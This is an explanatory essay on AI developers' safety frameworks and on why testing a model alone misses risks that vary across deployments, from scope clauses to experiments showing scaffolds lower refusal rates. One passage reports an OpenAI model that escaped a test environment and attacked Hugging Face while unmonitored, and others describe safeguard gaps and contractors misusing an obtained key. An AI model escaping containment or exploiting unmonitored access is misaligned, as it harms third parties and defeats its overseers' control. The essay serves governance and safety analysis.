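# Safety policies for AI models deployed in many different configurations

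## How one model becomes thousands of different deployments

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The name has since become a general term for such frameworks. Eleven other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the governance institute GovAI.

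A developer applies such a policy by testing a model a few times, mostly around its release. Customers then use the model in thousands of products, with instructions, tools and users that the developer may never see. Whether the policy's claims can be true of all those uses depends on how much the uses differ and who controls the differences.

### One model in three places

The *model* is the trained weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training. By itself, a language model takes in text and puts out text. The *configuration* is everything set up around the model for a particular use, including the system prompt (standing instructions that precede whatever the user types), the tools, the permissions, the memory, any fine-tuning, the safeguards and the logging. It also includes the *scaffold*, the software that calls the model repeatedly, splits up tasks or gives it tools. A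 model with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages, is an *agent*.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. It changes the weights, so strictly speaking it makes a new model, but it belongs with the configuration because customers apply it to a model the developer has already tested.

A *deployment* is one configuration used by particular people for a particular purpose. A *fleet* is all the deployments that run on one model or on one developer's models.

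Suppose a hospital, a bank and a model's developer all use the same model, with identical weights. The hospital uses it as a triage assistant that suggests how urgent a case is after a nurse types in the patient's symptoms. The bank uses it as a coding agent that edits the bank's software and runs the tests. The developer's researchers use it as an agent that writes training code and launches experiments overnight. The details in the table are invented, but real deployments differ in every way it lists.

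| | Hospital triage assistant | Bank's coding agent | Agent inside the developer | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Triage protocol, topics to avoid | Coding standards, today's task | A research goal, loosely worded | Deployer, then the user |
| Tools | Lookup of patient records | Terminal, file editor, test suite | Terminal, computing cluster, other agents | Deployer, within what the scaffold supports |
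| Permissions | Reads records, cannot change them | Edits a copy of the code, cannot release it | Launches training runs, reads internal code | Deployer |
| Memory | None between patients | Notes on the codebase | Shared notes kept for weeks | Maker of the scaffold |
| Fine-tuning | On the hospital's past cases | None | Experimental variants | Deployer or developer |
| Safeguards | Developer's filters plus the hospital's own | Developer's filters, isolated machine | Some filters off for research | Developer by default, deployer on top |
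| Logging | Hospital keeps records under privacy rules | Bank keeps full logs, developer sees single requests | Developer keeps everything | Deployer and platform |
| Users | Nurses short of time | Software engineers | Researchers | Deployer |
| Human oversight | A nurse decides every case | An engineer reviews the finished change | Spot checks | Deployer makes the rule, users apply it |

The same mistake can cause harm differently in each deployment. A wrong answer in the hospital does harm only if a nurse acts on it. A wrong command from the bank's agent takes effect as soon as the terminal runs it, but it changes only a copy of the code. At the developer, a subtle error in training code could pass into the next model and then into every deployment of that model.

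### Who controls the pieces

Several organisations share control of the hospital's assistant. The developer trained the model and runs default *safeguards*, which are any measures that prevent, detect or limit harm. The hospital may get the model through a *platform*, a cloud service that resells access to it. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model to use, and it may have bought the scaffold from a software vendor. For the in-house agent, one company fills every role.

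*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents this division of control in real products. For example, customers of the business-software company HubSpot can use its Breeze tool to build agents by filling in fields in ready-made prompts. HubSpot's system picks the model, always one of OpenAI's, and the customer chooses which actions need a person's approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a database entry changes can run in the background without it. Customers cannot inspect the model, and they may build agents that HubSpot did not foresee. By contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which the agent runs.

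Users also change the configuration, often on their own initiative. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve each action by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are probably still watching, but in a different way. If the bank's engineers behave like this, human oversight of the bank's deployment in its second year will differ from what the bank approved, even though the model and the written rules are the same.

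Much of what people call an agent's autonomy lies outside the model's weights. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on inspecting agents' code, proposes scoring autonomy from the orchestration code, or scaffold, without running the agent. Anthropic's researchers reached a compatible view from usage data. They describe autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", which the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design produce together.

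### How varied real deployments are

The AI Agent Index covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Nearly all of them run on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. On that narrow base, Staufer and colleagues found large differences in almost everything else:

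- Browser agents click and type on web pages. Many of the business platforms update customer records, and agents that work from a command line edit files and run commands.
- Three of the command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits. Four of the browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and Perplexity's Comet browser goes ahead without any such gate once the user has made a request.
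- Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hits a usage limit.
- Nine have no documented guardrails. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails as options for the customer to set up.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so a guardrail missing from the Index may exist without being publicly documented. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single domain, such as the triage assistant, and systems that companies use only internally, such as the in-house research agent. The full range of deployments is therefore probably wider than these 30 products.

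Anthropic could look at use directly. Its researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or querying a database) from the traffic that thousands of customers send to its models, and had Claude classify each call. Software engineering made up nearly half. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, none with more than a few percent. Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the two did not move together:

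| Group of similar actions | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

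The averages are also less reliable than their precision suggests. Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, so those shares are upper bounds. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to coding agents, which make many calls per task. Anthropic cannot link a customer's separate requests into one session or tell real actions from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests. It also drops any group of actions that too few customers perform. A triage assistant used at two or three hospitals would not appear in the data, and a developer's tests are least likely to have anticipated unusual deployments like this one.

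### What a responsible scaling policy is

The idea of the responsible scaling policy (RSP) came out of work on testing. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by the evaluation organisation METR (then called ARC Evals), defined an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. According to METR, a good RSP sets limits (which observations would show that continuing is unsafe), names the protections in place, describes the evaluations that would give early warning, commits the developer to a response that can include a pause, and provides accountability so that outsiders can check.

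In METR's example, tests show that a model could walk an amateur through making a bioweapon. The developer must then ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help, and that nobody can steal the weights. If it cannot ensure that users won't get the help, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot ensure that the weights are safe from theft, it secures them as well as it can and stops developing further models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

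Anthropic (2026) calls this structure *if-then*: if a model passes a certain level of dangerous ability, called a *capability threshold*, then stricter safeguards must follow. In its first policy, Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), somewhat like the graded containment levels of biology laboratories. In May 2025, it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that screen prompts and answers for content related to chemical and biological weapons.

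Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and gave two main reasons. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It also argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

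Version 3.0 replaced the fixed safety levels for future models with a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what mitigations are in place and how much risk remains. For more capable models, Anthropic now describes the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make, rather than listing the controls in advance. It recommends the most demanding of these standards for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them alone.

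The rewrite also removed the earlier pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that the pledge had always had an escape clause, which from the second version on let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they think an honest account of constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. A narrower commitment remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or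 if every competitor with such a model has stronger protections than its own.

### Policies judge models, and harm happens in deployments

All of these versions share a unit of assessment, since Anthropic assesses risk model by model. Three of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concern what an AI system can do. The fourth, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach. The agent inside the developer could meet that condition while the hospital's assistant, which has identical weights, does not.

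There is a good argument for judging models rather than individual deployments. All deployments of a model share its weights, and so any dangerous knowledge the weights contain. If testers try hard to bring out the most a model can do, known as *elicitation*, and it still cannot help anyone make a pathogen, then the hospital's and the bank's deployments cannot either, and one set of tests covers them all. Judging models is also practical, since there are only a handful of frontier models and a great many deployments.

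The argument holds only if testers draw out the model's capabilities as well as any later user will, whatever scaffold, tools and fine-tuning that user brings. METR recognised this in 2023 and used "scaling" to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as bigger models. But in October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low.

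Testing a model by itself is enough only while the developer can rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it can no longer do this for biology. Once a developer cannot rule them out, safety depends on the filters, permissions, logs and people around the model, which are part of each deployment's configuration and fall outside a test of the model alone.

Public evidence about whole configurations is scarce. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) have a published safety report on the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documents about the model alone may be falsely reassured.

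## Deciding which deployments and which risks the policy covers

A safety framework's scope clause, often only a paragraph or two, determines which deployments the framework covers, and its definition of severe or catastrophic harm determines which risks it covers. A developer can keep every promise in the framework and still not assess a use of the model that falls outside either one.

### Anthropic's scope clause

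Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its scope by what each Risk Report must cover. Each report covers the company's "models and actions" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include every publicly deployed model, but an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically treated as meeting this condition.

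The rule for internal models has had some effect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August 2026 report describes Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic does not plan to ship and has not put through its full set of pre-release tests.

But the rule names only misalignment and automated research. If an internal model's only new danger were its help with pathogens, Anthropic could leave the model out of the report. The rule also depends on a determination, so the report can omit an internal model whose risks nobody has assessed yet. And because the policy does not define "publicly deployed", a model offered only to a few selected customers might or might not count as public.

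Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any it has analysed. The clause does not require a new analysis when an old model gets new tools, a new group of users or fewer filters.

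Such a change could go unreported for months. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, with a coverage date of 15 July, and the next one could appear as late as mid-February. A contractor platform that opened on 16 July could therefore go undescribed for seven months. One that opened in August and closed in December might never be described, because it would have existed only between the two coverage dates. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy lapses in its mitigations, including temporary ones, but it can do so only if someone notices them.

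Under the policy, Anthropic assesses risk model by model, so it does not have to list configurations. It may also analyse similar models together. In practice it does separate some uses. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm is less likely from external use than from internal use. That distinction puts the agent inside the developer in one class and the hospital and the bank in the other.

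### How other scope clauses compare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that published frameworks share many parts, such as a timetable for evaluations and a procedure for updates, but that each takes its own approach to risk. One difference is their scope.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal obligations, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The latter is also the public summary of the fuller safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code, so it shows how one developer puts the Code into practice.

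OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer than Anthropic's policy to treating each deployment as the unit to be assessed. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses the risk. Its examples include frontier models OpenAI plans to release, significant agents it uses only internally, and significant changes in the conditions under which people use an existing model.

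In the table, a dash means that the main text of the framework has no rule on the matter.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Models whose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those already reported | Significant agents that substantially advance the capability frontier; extra safeguards at some thresholds | "In some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |
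| Customer-built systems | – | Only if OpenAI changes the deployment conditions, for example by adding significant new features | Update to the model's report if its use materially increases risk |
| Resale through clouds | No specific rule, but a designated officer reviews major deployment contracts | – | No specific rule, but safeguards take account of how OpenAI distributes the model |
| Fine-tuned versions | Only unauthorised modification | Enabling fine-tuning can trigger reassessment; OpenAI's own fine-tuned versions of a less capable model ordinarily need no extra measures | Update if further training materially changes capabilities |
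| Reduced safeguards | Trusted users may get exemptions from classifiers; reports cover noteworthy lapses | The case for safety may rest on trust in the users | Safeguards vary with the model and the deployment |
| Third-party test environments | Outside tests count as evidence; no rule for the testers' own systems | Same | Same |

The rows on customers and clouds are the emptiest, although most deployments belong in them. OpenAI's rule about changed conditions would apply if OpenAI decided to offer a new tool, but probably not if the bank decided to let its coding agent release code without review, because OpenAI would have changed nothing.

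The Frontier Governance Framework has a broader trigger, since a change in how people use the model can be enough. But OpenAI must have reasonable grounds to believe that the change has undermined its earlier assessment, so it has to know about the change. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if their capabilities have not materially changed, even if the fleet of deployments has changed a great deal.

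Policies also treat internal use unevenly. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with a "High" biological capability can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a model at that level requires security controls, but requires safeguards against misuse only if it is deployed externally. On that wording, OpenAI could give its own staff and contractors the model without a biological filter.

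Anthropic has a similar pair of documents, with its Transparency Hub listing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the scaling policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, both companies cover internal use less fully in the documents they wrote for regulators than in their voluntary ones, and an outsider relying on the regulatory documents would learn less about that use. This matters because Williams and Freund trace frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU partly to the voluntary frameworks.

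What safety policies cover is changing, mainly because of events inside the developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI is replacing its Preparedness Framework and has admitted that it was not monitoring the model that escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the incident, along with signs of critical cyber ability in the company's Astra model, made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Models in research stay in isolated environments, and internal deployment brings alignment tests and close monitoring.

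Anthropic has gone further on test environments that other organisations run. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says it has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. That request addresses the last row of the table, but it is not part of the scaling policy.

### Catastrophic risks or sector harms as well

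Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

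Suppose 200 hospitals use the triage assistant, and an update makes it underrate one kind of chest pain. If each hospital loses one patient a year as a result, 200 people die each year. That is too few deaths for the Preparedness Framework, and they would hardly count as a destabilisation of global systems. The total exceeds the figure of 50 only if deaths in separate hospitals count as one incident. A developer could therefore follow all three documents without ever looking for this fault.

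There are decent reasons for a safety policy to cover only the most severe risks. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the central measures against those risks. It leaves other harms to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. OpenAI likewise says that a high bar for inclusion gives the most severe risks the attention they deserve. A policy that can stop a release also needs clear conditions for stopping one. Outsiders can check whether a developer held back a model that had crossed a stated threshold much more easily than they can check a promise to prevent serious mistakes in medicine, banking and every other sector. Hospitals also know more about triage than an AI developer does, and they have legal duties of their own.

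OpenAI makes the requirement for clear conditions explicit. It fully tracks a dangerous capability only if the resulting harm meets five criteria:

- Someone can describe a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
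- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework on these grounds in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and said it would deal with the rest through its ban on political manipulation and its investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agrees that society has to solve part of the problem but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He points to the top threshold in the first version of the framework, which described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief they would normally resist. His objection is strongest at that level, because such a model could do enormous harm before any social remedy took effect. The severity criterion therefore seems a weak reason for leaving that ability out.

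The law has since brought part of the category back. The Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation among the risks it addresses, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. If OpenAI is right, the criterion of measurability favours harms that show up in a test of the model and filters out those that depend mostly on who uses it and how, which are the most likely to vary from one deployment to another.

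A usage policy also can't fully address sector harms, because a hospital can obey every rule in it and still run an assistant that misjudges chest pain. Anthropic's published assessments, board notifications and external reviews apply to the catastrophic risks in its Risk Reports, and nothing in the scaling policy extends them to errors like this. Keeping the scaling policy narrow is still defensible if Anthropic builds similar procedures elsewhere and tells readers in the scaling policy where to find them.

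A policy should probably let only catastrophic risks stop a release, but require developers to keep records that cover ordinary harms too. A deployment's permissions, filters, users and logs help determine both whether it can contribute to a catastrophe and how much ordinary harm it can do. A developer that collects these facts to assess one kind of risk therefore has most of what it needs to assess the other. If it finds a harm specific to one sector, such as medicine, it can report it to the hospital or its regulator without treating it as a reason to withdraw the model everywhere.

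### The inventory of configurations

Even a perfect scope clause does not help with a deployment the developer has forgotten. The clearest public example is Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even low-skilled attackers.

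The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. Anthropic later had a model read every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

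The same episode also shows that a scope clause based on models can miss a deployment. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover publicly deployed models, but the February 2026 report did not consider the feedback platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low rather than very low. If the policy had required an entry for each deployment, one reading "filters off, no logs, 50,000 users vetted by vendors" would have been hard to overlook.

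None of the frameworks in the table sets out an inventory of this kind in its main text. A useful one would hold a record for each deployment, or for each group of similar deployments, with enough detail to show which safety claims apply. For the hospital's triage assistant it might look like this, assuming that the hospital buys the product from a software vendor that reaches the model through a cloud platform:

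| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and responsible person | Suggests the urgency of emergency cases; head of emergency nursing | Hospital |
| Model | Named version, fine-tuned on the hospital's past cases | Developer, then vendor |
| Route of access | Vendor's product, through a cloud platform | Platform |
| Users and screening | 60 triage nurses with hospital logins | Hospital |
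| Tools and permissions | Looks up patient records, cannot change them | Vendor |
| Instructions, scaffold and memory | Triage protocol; vendor's release number; no memory between patients | Vendor |
| Safeguards running | Developer's filters and the hospital's own | Developer, hospital |
| Safeguards off or weakened | None; any exemption needs a reason, an approver and an end date | Developer |
| Logs | Hospital keeps full records; what the platform keeps is unknown | Hospital, platform |
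| Human oversight | A nurse decides every case; how often nurses overrule the assistant is unknown | Hospital |
| Worst credible harms | An urgent patient waits too long; someone gets past the interface and misuses the model's biological knowledge | Hospital, developer |
| Evidence | Developer's tests of the original model; none of the fine-tuned version | Developer, vendor |
| Last confirmed | Date and name for each entry | Everyone above |

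The record shows that the developer tested the original model and that the hospital is using a different one. This does not establish whether the difference is dangerous, but it does mean that the original tests cannot settle the question.

The developer cannot directly observe much of what the table records. For example, it cannot see whether nurses share a login or accept every suggestion without reading it. If the hospital has *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them, the developer cannot check old conversations either. Each entry therefore needs to be marked as observed, declared by a customer, or unknown. The table must allow "unknown" as an answer distinct from "none", because readers could otherwise take a blank in the field for weakened safeguards to mean that no safeguards were weakened.

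Filling in thirteen fields for every small business with an access key is impractical, so a developer can reasonably use one record for thousands of ordinary chat products that keep its default settings, as long as the record states how many it covers. A deployment is worth recording individually when it departs from those defaults in a way that affects risk, for instance when someone turns off a filter, changes the weights, lets an agent take irreversible actions, or gives access to people the developer has not screened.

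Comparing the inventory with a count from another source reveals omissions. Every access key should lead to a record, and so should every setting that can turn a safeguard off. The number of conversations a model handles should also match the number its filters examined. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts from its feedback platforms, so comparing those two numbers could have revealed a gap of up to 133 million exchanges without anyone reading them.

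Checking keys matters because people can misuse a deployment that is already in the inventory. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Anthropic confirmed, after an outside tip, that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was running without filters to block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but this access had been possible for several weeks. If the key had been tied to one inventory record and a list of permitted models, the first unauthorized request might have triggered an alarm.

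A stricter system would refuse any request that would run with weakened safeguards unless a current record allowed it. Anthropic says it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations, which could block some of these requests inside the company.

Two independent searches can also be used to estimate roughly how many deployments both missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a search through access keys finds 40 unrecorded deployments, a search through safeguard settings finds 30, and 20 of these appear in both. The settings search found half of the 40, so it probably found about half of all unrecorded deployments, and the total is probably near 60. Together the searches found 50, so about 10 remain. The estimate will be too low if one cause hides deployments from both searches, much as a single setting at Anthropic disabled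 both the blocking and the logging.

Outsiders cannot run these checks because they lack the keys and the traffic counts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed in August, presuming that it is not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic does not claim that its list is complete. It says that finding the gap in the feedback platforms makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

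## Why a test of one configuration does not settle the others

The inventory record for the hospital's triage assistant lists the developer's tests of the original model as its only evidence. Many other records would look similar, because few deployments are tested separately. How much those tests reveal about the hospital's or the bank's deployment depends on how much of its behaviour comes from the weights rather than the rest of the system.

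### Behaviour depends on more than the model

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the problem as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding and C is the context. Scaffolding here includes the prompt, memory, document retrieval, tools and user interface, so S covers most of a configuration. C covers the users, the kind of task and the human oversight.

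Two imaginary clinical deployments of one model illustrate the formula. The direct deployment passes each question to the model and returns its first answer, so someone who asks about a drug interaction gets an answer to the question as asked. The clarifying deployment makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything, so the same person gets an answer only after providing those details.

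Both deployments use the same weights, so any score that depends only on M is the same for both. Their behaviour differs, so that score cannot describe both correctly. In statistical terms, M does not *identify* B, because the same M is compatible with many values of B. A tester can avoid this problem only by holding S and C fixed or by showing that they don't affect B.

The argument is sound, but it does not show how much B changes. If S and C made little difference in practice, tests of the model would still be a good guide to every deployment.

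Vishwarupe and colleagues first checked whether existing benchmarks could detect such differences. Two trained coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight properties of an interaction, such as whether the system asks about unclear requests. None of the 16 measures whether an answer helps the user check it. Only τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, even partly measures whether users can steer how the model works. More realistic prompts do not fix this. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people hold real conversations with models, but it scores single answers and so loses most of what Chatbot Arena captures about conversation. A developer who replayed the hospital's questions one at a time would have the same problem.

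The coders agreed closely, but their checklist came from research on how people work with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different checklist would reveal different gaps. The 16 benchmarks they audited are also general ones, and none tests for dangerous capabilities like those in safety frameworks.

Their experiment is more direct. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four different system prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out details that a good answer would need. Coders who did not know which system prompt had been used scored each transcript from 0 to 2. The table shows the average scores on those twelve questions for how well each answer helped the user check it.

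| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude to the maximum score on all twelve questions and had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama had the highest average with the plain prompt, but Claude had the highest by a wide margin with the last prompt. Anyone who tested only one of these configurations would therefore have picked the wrong model for the other. If the hospital relied on an instruction like the last one and then switched models, the instruction might stop working even though its wording was the same.

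The study is small. Each figure is based on twelve transcripts, and only Claude's increase is clearly larger than chance would explain. The study varied the system prompt but not tools or memory, and it measured how checkable the answers were, which is not a direct measure of harm.

Testing whole systems also costs more than testing models, and it makes developers harder to compare because every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose testing all models inside the same few fixed scaffolds, which would keep the results comparable. Deployers already measure their own systems, but mostly for things like speed and completed tasks. The hospital might know that its nurses finish triage faster but not know whether they can spot a wrong answer.

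### The same questions in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger experiment. It put 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations and, after exclusions, produced 60,112 scored responses. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.
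- A set of opinion questions tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

In the simplest configuration, *direct access*, the model received the question in a single call. The others each added a scaffold. In *ReAct*, the model could alternate between reasoning and using a calculator, a scratchpad or a text search of the question. In the *critic* scaffold, the same model reviewed its first answer under a different prompt and could then revise it once. In *map-reduce*, the model split the question into smaller ones. Separate calls (the "workers") answered these, and a final call combined the results.

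Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting data and set a margin of 2 percentage points for counting a scaffold as equivalent to direct access. The table shows the share of safe responses with direct access and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct access | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
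| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

On average, ReAct and the critic barely changed measured safety, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe response for about every 14 questions. But map-reduce's average effect on the sycophancy questions was close to zero only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of cases with direct access and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

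Averages also hide differences between benchmarks. The critic scaffold counts as equivalent to direct access overall, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. Higher scores on TruthfulQA were the main reason the average held up. A hospital that added a cautious reviewer to its triage assistant could see a similar effect, with the assistant declining to call a case urgent even when the notes clearly show that it is.

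A smaller result is the most relevant to a safety framework. Llama refused 94.4% of the unsafe requests with direct access but 83.2% under map-reduce, so the share it did not refuse tripled, from 5.6% to 16.8%. Developers train refusal into the weights as a safeguard, and here it weakened even though the weights had not changed.

### Lost answer options and changed instructions

Much of the map-reduce effect arose because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model mostly dropped the answer options when it split up the question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, and in 75 of them the original question contained option markers such as "(A)". Those markers reached the first worker in none of the 75 runs, the second worker in three and the third in five. The final call received the whole question, but it had to choose an option based on answers from workers that mostly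 had not received the options.

To measure how much the dropped options mattered, Gringras gave them back to every worker and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2. It recovered none of the loss for Llama, although Llama had lost less. Gringras also told the workers to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery. Dropped options therefore probably explain much, but not all, of the loss on these two benchmarks for most models.

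Question format also affects scores when there is no scaffold. In a separate study of 220 questions, Gringras compared multiple-choice versions with open-ended ones. On the open-ended versions, measured safety was 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 points higher on BBQ, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 9.2 points lower. These gaps combine the effects of question format and scoring method, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

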